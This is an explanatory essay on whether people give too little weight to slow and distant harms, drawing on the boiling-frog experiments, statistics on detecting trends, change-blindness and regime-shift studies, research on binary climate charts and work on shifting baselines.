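# Whether people give too little weight to slow and distant harms

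## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Many writers hold that people react strongly to sudden dangers but give too little weight to harms that build up slowly or lie far in the future. They have made this claim about climate change, soil erosion and antibiotic resistance, and more recently about falling birth rates and a gradual handover of decisions to artificial intelligence. Several disciplines study parts of the idea using their own terms. Ecologists write about shifting baselines, which are standards of "normal" that move along with the trend. Economists write about discounting, which means giving future costs less weight than present ones.

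People often illustrate the claim with a fish that does not notice water or a frog that sits still while someone slowly boils it. They tend to use the two images interchangeably, although the images describe different things, and the history of each gives some reason for caution.

### The fish

The saying about fish and water is usually credited to Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, who told audiences that nobody knows who discovered water but that it wasn't a fish. *Theuth in Plato's Philebus*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, lists his uses of the line from 1966 on. McLuhan himself credited it to "a wit" in *The Marfleet Lectures* (1967). The anthropologist Ralph Linton had made the same point about culture in 1945, in a passage that appears in *How Can Culture Be Both Everywhere and Invisible?* (2008). Linton wrote that a deep-sea creature would learn of water only if an accident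 brought it up into the air, and that people likewise became aware of having a culture only when they met someone else's.

An older printed use, perhaps not the oldest, is in *Mystery of Ether* (1914), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star of a lecture by the British physicist Oliver Lodge. Lodge was defending the ether, a substance physicists had supposed to fill all space and carry light. He argued that the senses need change and variety, which the ether does not offer, so people overlook it as a deep-sea fish would overlook water. He added that such a fish would deny that water existed and even persecute anyone who suggested it.

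None of these speakers was talking about slow change. The fish doesn't notice water because it has never known anything else. That may describe a person born after a change, but it is a poor description of someone who lives through it.

Another problem with Lodge's fish is that the ether does not exist. In *The Ether of Space* (1909), Lodge called it "by far the most substantial thing" in the material universe. Yet Michelson and Morley had looked in 1887 for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether on the speed of light and found none, and Lodge's own machine of 1891, which passed light between two spinning metal discs, gave only negative results. Physicists later dropped the idea. Lodge treated people's failure to perceive the ether, and the scorn of those who denied it, as what one should expect if it were real, so nothing an audience could say would count against him. Anyone who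 says that the public is blind to a slow harm can end up reasoning the same way. They can avoid this by using a record of the harm that does not depend on who notices it.

### The frog

In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog in cool water that is heated slowly never senses the danger and cooks. Nineteenth-century physiologists ran the relevant experiments to learn how much of a frog's behaviour depends on its brain.

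In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the seat of the soul, put frogs in water and heated it from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes, or 3.8 °C a minute. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. An intact frog became uneasy at 25 °C and more agitated as the heat rose, according to an account in *Nature* of 4 December 1873, which Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs* reprints. It struggled in vain to get out and died at 42 °C, according to the end of the passage, which appears in Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive*.

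Three years later Heinzmann tested both brainless and intact frogs, sometimes warming one part of the body and sometimes the whole animal. Frogs were suitable because their bodies stay close to the temperature of the surrounding water. Heinzmann raised the temperature from 21 to 37.5 °C over about 90 minutes, less than 0.2 °C a minute, and reported that some intact frogs made no reflex movement. Very many attempts failed before one succeeded, and later readers disagree on whether Heinzmann heated any intact frog to a lethal temperature.

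Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly in 1875. In each of two trials, an unharmed frog, two-thirds under water, sat through a rise from about 20 °C to 38 °C in one case and 36.5 °C in the other over roughly two and a quarter hours, and eventually stopped breathing. In another trial he turned up the flame partway through, and the water warmed by 3 °C in five minutes. That frog became very agitated and tried to escape.

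William Sedgwick, reviewing the conflict in 1888, attributed it to the speed of heating, since Goltz had heated his frogs about twenty times as fast as Heinzmann. Speed may not fully explain it. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a reply in the same dispute, pointed out that in the later stages of heating, the frogs' responses to chemicals weakened or vanished along with their responses to heat. If so, a frog may stay still because it can no longer react, rather than because it hasn't noticed the heat.

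Modern biologists mostly call the legend false. Douglas Melton of Harvard said in 1995 that a frog put into boiling water would die, not jump out, and that one put into cold water would leave before it got hot. In 2002, the zoologist Victor Hutchison described how researchers find the highest temperature a frog can bear. They warm the water by about 1 °C a minute, and the frog grows more and more active and jumps out if it can. That is five to eight times as fast as Heinzmann and Fratscher warmed their frogs, so it does not contradict their results. In 2018, Agustín Camacho and colleagues in São Paulo ran a closer test, warming bullfrogs in a dry container at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, whatever the rate. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed and died. The slowest of these rates roughly matches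 Heinzmann's, though not Fratscher's. So a healthy frog generally leaves if it can, and the remaining evidence for the legend comes from a few animals tested in the 1870s.

How frogs behave isn't evidence of how people behave in any case. The story fits real and imaginary dangers equally well, and people have used it to raise nearly every sort of alarm. A *Chicago Tribune* columnist used it in 1960 against people who wanted to ease Cold War tensions. An American survivalist used the same reasoning in 1980 to explain why nobody else saw society's collapse coming. Crispin Tickell, a British diplomat, applied it to climate change in 1990.

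### Slow harm, distant harm and creeping normality

A slow harm builds up over years or generations through changes that are each too small to stand out. A distant harm has its main effects far in the future. A harm can have one of these properties without the other, though writers often treat them as the same. Corrosion in an old city's water mains is slow and near, because the rust takes decades to build up but the pipes are already bursting. Climate change is slow, and its largest effects are distant. A flash flood is sudden and near. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in two hundred years would be sudden and distant, because nothing would get worse until it struck.

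The difference between slow and distant harms affects what counts as evidence. If a city neglects its water mains, the reason can't be that the harm is distant, and if governments neglected the asteroid, the reason couldn't be that the harm was slow. The most common example is neglect of climate change, which is both slow and distant, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Creeping normality occurs when people accept a change that comes in small steps but would have rejected it if it had come all at once. The geographer Jared Diamond used the term to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees. Creeping normality is hard to prove because it depends on how people would have responded to a sudden change that did not happen. To show it, a researcher would need to compare similar people facing the same total change, some in one step and some in many.

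Even then, people who accept a gradual loss but would have fought a sudden one of the same size aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a town loses a tenth of its jobs. If this takes thirty years, most of the people affected can retire, retrain or move, which they couldn't do in a week. The gradual loss does less harm, so residents may be right to resist it less. Creeping normality is a mistake only when the slow change ends up as bad as the sudden one would have been.

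### Noticing, caring and acting

Someone who says that people ignore slow harms may mean that people fail to notice them, notice but do not care enough, or care but do not act. These three problems have different remedies and require different evidence. Better measurement, for example, does little for people who already know about a harm. The term "underweighting" covers all three, and means giving a harm less attention, concern or effort than it deserves by a stated standard. The standard must be stated because the term otherwise expresses only the speaker's priorities.

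To test whether people notice slow changes, researchers can ask them how much a fish stock or a crime rate has changed and compare their answers with the measured record. It is fairer to judge those answers by what a careful observer could have concluded from the same information, because the record alone is too strict a standard. A farmer who has had ten erratic harvests may be unable to detect a decline of 1 percent a year, and it would be odd to fault him for missing it. A person who reports a decline where the figures are flat has also misjudged the trend.

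The least controversial standard for judging whether people give a harm too little weight is consistency, since records can't show how much concern a harm deserves. Researchers could describe the same loss, with the same victims and the same probability, to some people as a single blow and to others as forty small steps. If the second group is less concerned, and the slow version gives the victims no extra chance to adapt, the respondents have made a mistake by their own standards. However, a person who is indifferent to both versions would pass this test. Consistency also doesn't settle the case of distant harms, because some people defend giving later harms less weight. The dispute with them is over how much less, so a critic who says "too little" needs to propose a figure or at least a principle.

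Inaction should count as evidence only if an available step would have been worthwhile for whoever could have taken it. Inaction alone is weak evidence because there may have been no remedy, the remedy may have been worse than the harm, or it may have worked only if many others joined in. For example, Goltz's intact frog noticed the heat at 25 °C and cared a good deal, but it died because it could not get out.

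### Olson's "Slow Problems" and Rejeski's threshold

Robert Olson, a senior fellow at the Institute for Alternative Futures, gives one of the fuller statements of the claim in *Missing the Slow Train* (2016). He gathers existing theories, without adding a new one, around a category he calls "Slow Problems". These are deteriorations over decades, generations or centuries in which "small, hardly noticeable changes add up to produce large effects". His examples include aquifer depletion, soil erosion, antibiotic resistance, decaying bridges, diabetes and climate change.

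Two of his figures show why a low yearly rate is a poor guide to the eventual total. World population had grown by 1.13 percent in the previous year, and he cited the United Nations projection that it would rise from 7.3 billion to 11.2 billion in 2100. Steady growth of 1.13 percent would give about 19 billion, so the projection assumes that growth slows a great deal. Warming had averaged 0.13 °C a decade over fifty years. At that pace the rest of the century would add about 1.1 °C, but the upper projection he cited was 4.8 °C, which assumes that warming speeds up. Someone who simply extended the current trends would be far too alarmed about population and far too calm about warming.

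Olson explained the neglect of Slow Problems by drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argues that human brains respond best to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Gilbert also stresses certainty. Olson added simple causes and argued that Slow Problems lack all six features. This weakens his argument as much as it strengthens it, because if six things differ at once, nobody can tell which one accounts for the neglect. In his own example, influenza sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year and causes little alarm, whereas terrorists who killed a few dozen people with a germ weapon would dominate the news. But an influenza season is over in months, so it causes little alarm because it has no villain, not because it is slow.

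Gilbert uses hair loss to illustrate the effect of speed. People pay little attention as their hair thins with age, but they would be horrified to wake up bald. That is partly because sudden hair loss is unusual and suggests illness. The speed of a change is evidence about its cause, so some of the extra alarm at fast changes is reasonable.

Olson also reported a suggestion by David Rejeski, of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, that many important social, economic and technological changes escape public and political notice if they fall below a threshold of roughly 2 to 3 percent a year. US population growth of about 1 percent draws little attention, while college tuition and health care costs, which are growing at more than 6 percent, make headlines.

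The threshold is an estimate, and Olson gave no data for it. The examples also differ in more than speed, since families receive bills for tuition and medical care but not for population growth. Diabetes is a poor fit because Olson lists it among the problems that newspapers neglect, even though the forecast Olson quoted, from 285 million people in 2010 to 592 million in 2035, is growth of about 3 percent a year, the very top of Rejeski's range. A percentage rate has no clear meaning for temperature, because it depends on where the scale puts its zero.

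The claim is also somewhat circular. Olson wrote that Slow Problems fall below this kind of threshold "by definition". If a problem has to escape notice to belong to the category, finding that the whole category escapes notice is not evidence for the claim. A real test would pick trends for their speed alone, some harmful and some not, and then measure how much attention each received.

Still, the arithmetic behind Rejeski's suggestion is sound and explains its appeal. A quantity that shrinks by a fraction *r* each year is (1 − *r*)^*t* of its original size after *t* years, and it halves in ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *r*) years.

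| Yearly decline | Lost after 2 years | Lost after 40 years | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 33 percent | 69 |
| 2.5 percent | 5 percent | 64 percent | 27 |
| 6 percent | 12 percent | 92 percent | 11 |

According to Olson, a political appointee in the American government stays in the job for about two years. Something that declines by 1 percent a year loses 2 percent in that time, which a single good season can hide. Over a working life of forty years, it loses a third of its starting level.

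## Why a slow trend is hard to see in noisy experience

A decline becomes large enough to tell apart from ordinary ups and downs somewhere between a loss of 2 percent and a loss of a third. Statisticians can estimate when that happens, and therefore how soon a careful observer could have noticed the decline.

### How long a trend takes to show

Weather stations and ozone monitors produce the kind of data for which analysts have worked this out. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give an approximate formula for the number of years of monthly measurements that an analyst needs to detect a steady trend:

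n* ≈ [(3.3σ/|ω|) · √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here n* is the number of years and ω is the trend per year. The noise is what remains after removing the trend and the seasonal cycle. Its standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of a month's departure from that pattern, and φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. If unusually warm months tend to follow one another, φ is above zero, and chance alone produces long runs that look like trends.

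The formula comes from the standard error of the estimated trend, which is about σ/n^(3/2) multiplied by the square root in the formula. This error shrinks quickly as n grows because each extra year adds data and also gives the trend more time to build up. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real when the estimate is more than twice its standard error. For the estimate to pass that test nine times out of ten, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors, which is two for the test and 1.3 as a margin for chance error. Setting |ω| equal to 3.3 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

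Suppose monthly temperatures have a σ of 1 °C and a φ of 0.2.

| Trend per year | Years to detect | Total warming by then | Accumulated warming (degree-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 °C | 17 | 0.99 °C | 8.2 |
| 0.03 °C | 26 | 0.79 °C | 10.4 |
| 0.015 °C | 42 | 0.63 °C | 13.1 |

If a trend is half as steep, the analyst needs only about 1.6 times as long to detect it, so the total change by then is smaller. Slowness alone therefore does not prevent an observer who keeps full records from detecting a large change.

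The last column of the table shows the sum of each year's temperature rise above the starting point. If a harm such as failing harvests does damage every year in proportion to how far conditions have changed, the slower trend does more total damage before anyone can detect it.

Few people keep full weather records. Someone who remembers only the past ten years could reliably detect a temperature trend only if it were at least 0.13 °C a year. That person would probably never detect a rise of 0.03 °C a year, however large the total became.

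Harvests are harder to judge than monthly temperatures because they come only once a year. If a farmer's yields vary by 15 percent from year to year and fall each year by 1 percent of their original level, then by the same reasoning the farmer would need about 31 years to detect the decline. By then, yields would have fallen by nearly a third.

Noise also varies from place to place. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a trend of 5 percent a decade in ground-level ozone would take 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 years in Samoa. Detection takes roughly 50 percent longer if an instrument is replaced halfway through the record and nobody knows how much the readings jumped, because the analyst must estimate the jump as well as the trend. A person who moves to another town has much the same problem in separating a slow change from the difference between the two places.

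The formula assumes that the trend is steady, but real trends speed up and slow down. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) uses NASA's global temperature record to illustrate the problem. An analyst who fits one straight line to the whole record misses when the rate of warming changed. If warming has recently sped up, the line averages the new rate with the slower earlier one, so its slope is lower than the current rate of warming.

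### Missing a gradual change in plain sight

People can miss gradual changes even when there is no noise. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one object faded in or out over 12 seconds. Participants knew something would change and were looking for it, and they found 64 percent of the changes. People who saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change were right 16 percent of the time.

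The changes were large enough that nine other observers found 97 percent of them when the experimenters swapped the two pictures instantly. Another group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered picture. This group found 57 percent, not significantly different from the result for gradual fades.

In a second experiment, an object changed colour. Observers found 92 percent of the instant changes, 41 percent of those hidden by a blank screen and 31 percent of the gradual ones. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, so observers did only a little better than chance on the gradual changes. Large altered areas were not reliably easier to find than small ones in either experiment.

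Simons and colleagues attribute these results to attention. A sudden change attracts attention, but people notice a gradual one only if they are already looking at the right spot. They suggest that people who expect to notice any visible change may not bother to memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study came up with her own method of studying the picture at the start, closing her eyes until the fade was over, and then comparing what she saw with what she remembered.

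Her method resembles keeping a record, and it suggests that people may do better by comparing two dates far apart than by watching closely all the time. But a 12-second fade is very different from a 40-year decline, and Simons and Rensink have since warned about common mistakes in what researchers infer from change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. People can also fail to see a change in progress and still notice its result, as they do when hair has grown long.

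### Judging whether a process has changed

When evidence is noisy, people have to not only notice a difference but also judge whether a run of odd results means that something has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this with two urns of coloured balls. Every sequence began with draws from an urn that held mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn, so Massey and Wu could compare the participants' answers with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities from evidence.

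In the first study, 40 people estimated after each of ten draws how likely it was that the switch had happened. The chance of a switch ranged from 2 to 20 percent per draw, and the mix of balls in the urns ranged from 60:40, where each ball is weak evidence, to 90:10. When the chance of a switch was highest and the evidence was clearest, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points under Bayes' rule, but participants raised it by 12. When the chance was lowest and the evidence was noisiest, the figures were 6 and 2. People under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations.

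Random error might explain some of this, since someone who should answer 100 percent can err only downwards. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second study, with 32 students, in which the correct final answers were close to 40, 50 or 60 percent in every setting. Participants now tended to overestimate the chance of a switch when the process was stable and the evidence noisy, and they underestimated it when the process was changeable and the evidence clear.

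The contrast was largest in the third study, in which 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have predicted blue as soon as the blue urn became more likely than the red one. On average, they first predicted blue when the probability of a switch had reached 90 percent in the clearest and most changeable setting, but 11 percent in the noisiest and most stable one.

Massey and Wu call this pattern "system neglect". People respond mainly to the latest signals and too little to how reliable those signals are or how often the process changes. In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) found the same pattern in 30 people who did the task in a brain scanner.

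These results give little support to the idea that people are generally slow to recognise change. Much everyday experience resembles the noisy and stable setting, where two of the three studies found people too quick to see a change. But the urns differ from slow harms in an important way, because they switch all at once instead of drifting. If people respond mainly to striking signals, they may worry about a slow trend after a hot summer and stop worrying after a cool one.

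### Turning a trend into a yes or no

Some trends reach people as a series of events that either happen or don't, such as a lake freezing over. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether presenting a gradual trend this way makes it more striking. They wanted a remedy for what they call the "boiling frog" effect, citing as evidence a survey in which many Floridians could not detect five-year increases in temperature. The survey is weak evidence of a human failing because, with the noise assumed in the table above, a five-year trend would have to reach 0.36 °C a year, or 1.8 °C in total, before even an analyst with monthly records could reliably detect it.

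Their experiments are more informative. They recruited 799 Americans and analysed the answers of the 766 who passed an attention check and looked at the graph for at least two seconds. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town known for cold winters and skating on its lake. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. There were 18 pairs of graphs, and in each pair the temperatures and the freezing record had the same correlation with time.

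Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.6 in the temperature group and 7.5 in the lake group. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although only the temperature group had seen any temperatures. The difference in perceived impact appeared again in a replication with 440 people. It also appeared when Liu and colleagues drew a trend line through the temperatures, so the temperature group had not simply overlooked the rise.

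A careful reader should infer more warming from the lake graph than from a temperature graph with the same correlation with time. If a lake freezes whenever the winter is colder than some threshold, a record of whether it froze leaves out how cold each winter was, which weakens the correlation with time by about a fifth. A freezing record with a correlation of 0.47, one of the values in the experiment, would therefore come from temperatures with a correlation of about 0.59. The ratings of the two graphs differed in the same direction.

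The lake graph also shows a serious loss. At a correlation of 0.47, the chance that the lake freezes falls from about 90 percent at the start of the record to about 10 percent at the end. People who had just read about skating in the town could reasonably consider that impact large.

A second experiment used five real lakes, so both graphs came from the same winters. Among the 235 people analysed, the lake group rated the impact at 7.8 and the temperature group at 6.7. This design avoids the artificial matching, but Liu and colleagues chose the lakes with the strongest freezing trends and used whatever temperature records went with them, so the freezing graphs may have been unusually striking.

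Liu and colleagues suspected that yes-or-no data create the illusion of a change point, a moment when the process behind a series shifts abruptly. They tested this by showing 392 people new graphs with a constant underlying rate of change, and so no change points. Even so, 73 percent of the lake group and 56 percent of the temperature group reported one. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year.

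Those percentages probably overstate the illusion. The instructions defined a change point as "any point which has a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", and a single extreme winter would fit that definition. Some participants who answered yes may have meant only that one year stood out.

The illusion also seems to explain little of the difference in concern. People who reported a change point rated the impact higher, at 7.6 against 6.7, but if equal shares of both groups had reported one, the gap between the groups would have shrunk by only about a fifth. That estimate is rough, because the yes-or-no question may miss differences in how sharp the break looked. Among people who saw no change point or were unsure, the lake group still gave higher ratings, 6.9 against 6.5. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the lake graphs are easier to read and that a lost skating season moves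 people more than a temperature does.

### Whether the illusion is a bias

Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that looks for change points using Bayes' rule. For each year *i* in a record, the model calculates

P(change at *i* | data) ∝ P(data | change at *i*) × P(change at *i*)

The model starts with every year equally likely to be the year *i* when the change happened. For the lake, it assumes one probability of freezing before year *i* and another after it. For temperature, it assumes one average before and another after, with the same scatter throughout. Liu and colleagues ran the model on 30 pairs of gradually changing series. The probabilities clustered around fewer years in the freezing records than in the temperature records, much as the participants' answers had.

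The difference between the temperature and freezing records comes from their scatter. In the temperature model, a slow drift can look like ordinary variation around an average. When Liu and colleagues set the variance to less than half its true value, the model picked out particular years more sharply. A freezing record has no separate measure of scatter, because the probability of freezing already determines how much the results vary.

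The model assumes exactly one change point and no gradual trend, so it cannot show that an ideal reasoner would fall for the illusion and prefer a sudden change to a slow one. Its results show that someone who already believes in a sudden change will be surer of its date with yes-or-no data.

Whether the participants were biased depends on what they could have known. Some real processes shift abruptly, and a steady decline can look like a sudden drop in a record that has only a yes or no for each of 80 winters. Someone who sees a sudden drop in such a record may be relying on an assumption that works well elsewhere. A better test would offer people both explanations and compare their choices with the results of a model that allows for both.

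### Whether yes-or-no charts inform or mislead

The impact ratings have no correct answer, so they can't show whether the lake group worried too much or the temperature group too little. An average of 6.6 out of 10 isn't obviously apathy either. Researchers could test whether a chart informs people by asking questions with correct answers, such as how often the lake froze in the first and last 20 years, or how often it will freeze in the next ten.

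A chart that raises concern by making a gradual decline look like a sudden break could also lead people to expect too little further change. If they think the lake changed suddenly in 1980 and has been stable since, they may assume the worst is over when there is more to come.

Liu and colleagues recommend showing yes-or-no charts alongside the continuous data where possible, and they warn that the charts can oversimplify. They do not know whether the effect lasts or leads anyone to act. Their participants also saw 80 years of data in one sitting, unlike people living through a change. Some of the benefit may come from having the record at all. In another of their experiments, participants who saw either kind of graph perceived a greater impact than a control group that received no climate information.

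A yes-or-no record is also a poor guide to any single year. Lake Champlain in Vermont used to freeze every winter, but in 2026 it froze for the first time in seven years, according to Science News' *Cold hard truths on climate change*. On a chart of frozen and unfrozen winters, 2026 looks the same as a winter from the years when the lake always froze. Because of this lost detail, statisticians would need about 16 percent more years to detect a small trend from yes-or-no data than from the temperatures themselves, even with the threshold between yes and no in the most favourable place.

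The idea for the study came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, describes how Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, talked to long-term residents and searched newspaper archives for the history of skating there. Residents missed skating on the lake, and Liu told Grist that people had "definitely noticed" they were getting onto it less, but did not necessarily connect this with climate change. They would have learned little about the ice from a chart of frozen and unfrozen winters, and would also have needed the temperatures to see why the skating had gone.

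## How people's idea of normal moves with the trend

The Princeton residents who missed skating on Lake Carnegie were comparing recent winters with ones they remembered. A newcomer would not remember the earlier winters, and a resident who had half forgotten them would miss them less. Both would underestimate the change because of a shifting baseline.

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described shifting baselines among scientists in his own field. He argued that each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later changes from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. If a stock falls by 30 percent in each of three successive careers, each generation will correctly report a 30 percent loss, though about two-thirds of the original fish will be gone. Jones (2021), in *The role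 of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, writes that Pauly expected scientists to get used to the gradual loss of species and to choose the wrong reference points for managing what was left.

The psychologist Peter Kahn came to a similar idea in the same year by talking to children. He and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 Black children in the first, third and fifth grades in inner-city Houston. In *Environmental Amnesia*, Kahn (2015) recalls that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, but only one-third thought Houston had any. This surprised him because the smell of the city's oil refineries was distinct on many days. He concluded that people need to compare a polluted place with a cleaner one to understand pollution, and that these children had had little chance to do so. In *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, Kahn (2026) describes a wider pattern in which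 each generation bases its idea of normal nature on its childhood surroundings.

The interviews show that many children did not recognise the air pollution around them, but they do not establish a shifting baseline. The children had known little else, so they might have answered the same way if Houston's air had been equally dirty for fifty years, or had been getting cleaner. Some may also have learned the word "pollution" at school without connecting it with a familiar smell.

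### Never knowing and forgetting

In generational amnesia, the baseline shifts because younger people never knew the earlier state, so no individual has to forget anything. Fisher (2021), writing for the BBC, reports that Kahn and a co-author, Weiss, say people may recall their own lives well while humanity as a whole loses track of what nature used to be like.

In personal amnesia, people forget or revise what they themselves experienced. Suppose a sixty-year-old fisherman insists that catches have always been about the same size as they are now, but his own logbooks show that they were twice as large in his twenties.

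If older people remember earlier conditions that younger people never knew, talking with each other can restore the baseline, but if the older people have forgotten too, somebody has to find records such as logbooks. Generational amnesia also develops more slowly, because one generation takes decades to replace another, while a person can forget within a few years.

### How a lagging baseline hides a steady trend

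Suppose that a quantity *x* changes by ω a year and that people compare it with its value L years earlier. The change they feel in year *t* is

x(t) − x(t − L) = ωL

The change people feel equals the yearly rise multiplied by the number of years their idea of normal lags behind, so it stays the same however long the trend runs. If temperatures rise by 0.03 °C a year and the lag is four years, people feel 0.12 °C of warming in the tenth year and the same amount in the eightieth, when the total has reached 2.4 °C. An analyst with full records, by contrast, gets better evidence of the trend every year.

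Ordinary variation is much larger than 0.12 °C. With the same monthly noise as in the earlier temperature example, yearly averages would typically differ from the trend by about 0.35 °C, so more than a third of years would feel cooler than normal.

People notice more of a trend when their idea of normal lags further behind the present. Someone aged 50 who still judges the weather by what it was like when they were 10 has a lag of 40 years and feels 1.2 °C of warming. Generational amnesia therefore hides less of a trend than a memory that goes back only four years. But generational amnesia doesn't fade with time, because younger people with later baselines keep replacing older people who die, and the average lag stays about the same.

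People whose baseline lags by L years would notice if the warming sped up, because the change they feel depends on its current pace. Their sense of the loss would be least accurate after a trend had ended. Once L years had passed since the last loss, they would feel no loss, even though all the damage remained. They would feel the full size of a sudden collapse, like that of the cod off Newfoundland, but only for L years.

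A lagging baseline is often useful. A gardener deciding what to plant next spring does better to go by the past few years than by the climate of 1900. But it is a mistake to judge the total change by those same few years. People's baselines also shift with changes that conservationists welcome. Jones cites a case in rural Scotland where local people passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland, and a generation later they stopped anyone from felling the trees.

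### Weather that stops being worth a comment

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts to find out how quickly people's idea of normal weather adjusts. The posts came from 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted a post as about the weather if it contained a word from a list, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 posts.

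For every county and week, the researchers compared the number of weather posts with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average for that week. Because temperatures had changed more since then in some counties and seasons than in others, they could test whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them several years in a row.

People did comment less. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the 1980s average drew extra comment at first, but no extra comment after more than five years of such cold. This pattern is consistent with people basing their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. So a lag of about four years, as in the example above, is realistic for this kind of comment. Extra comment on hot, humid weeks faded even sooner, although Moore and colleagues could estimate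 the timing less precisely.

People might have commented less on unusual temperatures because they had adapted, with warmer clothes or air conditioning, so that the temperatures no longer did them much harm. Or they might have come to expect temperatures that bothered them as much as ever. To distinguish these explanations, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two standard systems for rating positive and negative language. Mood was worse in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid ones, and it was still worse after five to ten years of repeated exposure, long after comments about the weather had declined.

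If people had adapted to the temperatures, their mood should have recovered as they stopped commenting on them, but it did not. Moore and colleagues therefore conclude that people had normalised the temperatures without adapting. Creeping normality can be justified when slow change gives people extra time to adjust, but by this measure the extra time had not helped them.

Twitter posts show what people think is worth telling others, which is different from what they remember. Someone who doesn't post about a hot August may still say, when asked, that summers used to be cooler, but Moore and colleagues didn't ask people what they remembered. They also didn't follow the same people for years. They inferred the effect of repeated exposure by comparing places and seasons with different weather histories, and some of the residents had presumably moved there recently. Media organisations wrote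 less than 5 percent of the posts in a sample that the researchers inspected, but editors' ideas of what is newsworthy may influence what everyone else posts about.

Mood is also a narrow measure of adaptation, since air conditioning could save lives without improving anyone's mood. Although Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, their firmest evidence comes from cold weeks. When they included hot weeks in less humid places, the initial rise in comment was smaller and they could say much less about how it faded.

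Moore and colleagues then applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100, under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large compared with 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero compared with the moving baseline, and 26 percent of years were cooler than people would have expected. The lag formula predicts this result once realistic noise is included. The result suggests that people may never feel much warming if they judge only by recent average temperatures, but they can also judge by floods, droughts, wildfires, thermometers and the news.

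### What a survey has to show

Researchers can ask people directly what they remember, but the answers are easy to misread. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues set out the conditions a study must meet to infer either kind of amnesia. As Jones explains them, researchers first need biological data confirming that the environment changed enough for people to notice. To infer generational amnesia, they must also find that people of all ages describe the present accurately, but that knowledge of the past depends on age or experience. To infer personal amnesia, they must find that age and experience make no difference, and that people who lived through the change believe the past was like the present.

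| What the records show | What people report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A change | Older or more experienced people know of it, and others do not | Generational amnesia |
| A change | People who lived through it say the past was like the present | Personal amnesia |
| Little or no change | Older people report a change | Memory illusion |
| Little or no change | People of all ages report none | Accurate perception |

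A memory illusion is a false recollection of the past. Without records of past conditions, a researcher can't tell a memory illusion from generational amnesia, because in both cases older people report more change than younger people do.

Papworth and colleagues applied their conditions to three cases. Two involved hunters in Central Africa, where the researchers lacked the wildlife data to confirm what the hunters told them. The third was a village in Yorkshire, where they could compare villagers' answers with bird counts. Older and more experienced villagers were better at naming the three garden birds that had been most common in the past, which is evidence of generational amnesia among younger and less experienced villagers. Some villagers thought nothing had changed, and they tended to name today's common birds as the common birds of the past. This suggests personal amnesia, in which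 people project the present onto the past.

According to Jones, few other studies meet the conditions. In a survey of 108 fishermen in the Gulf of California, the youngest generation named only a fifth as many depleted species as the oldest and a quarter as many depleted fishing sites. Records suggest that stocks there had fallen steeply, but the researchers assumed that older fishermen were more experienced and did not check the answers against the records. In Florida, researchers measured the experience of coral reef scientists by the hours they had spent diving, which is better than using age. But their evidence that the reefs had declined came from the same scientists, so if the older divers exaggerated the decline, the evidence would be exaggerated too.

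In a survey of 300 adults in 13 Bolivian villages, older people recognised more of the deforestation and local extinctions than younger hunters did. The researchers had independent evidence of these changes.

### How often older people have the higher baseline

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people of different ages or levels of experience. The studies contained 77 measures, on subjects from fish catches to rainfall, and 64 showed a clear difference between the groups. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 (86 percent), meaning they described a better past or reported more decline, and younger people had it in the other nine.

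Soga and Gaston reached these figures by vote counting. They recorded the direction of each result and ignored its size and statistical significance, because the studies differed too much for them to calculate an average effect. A small difference among 20 fishermen would therefore count as much as a large one among 2,000.

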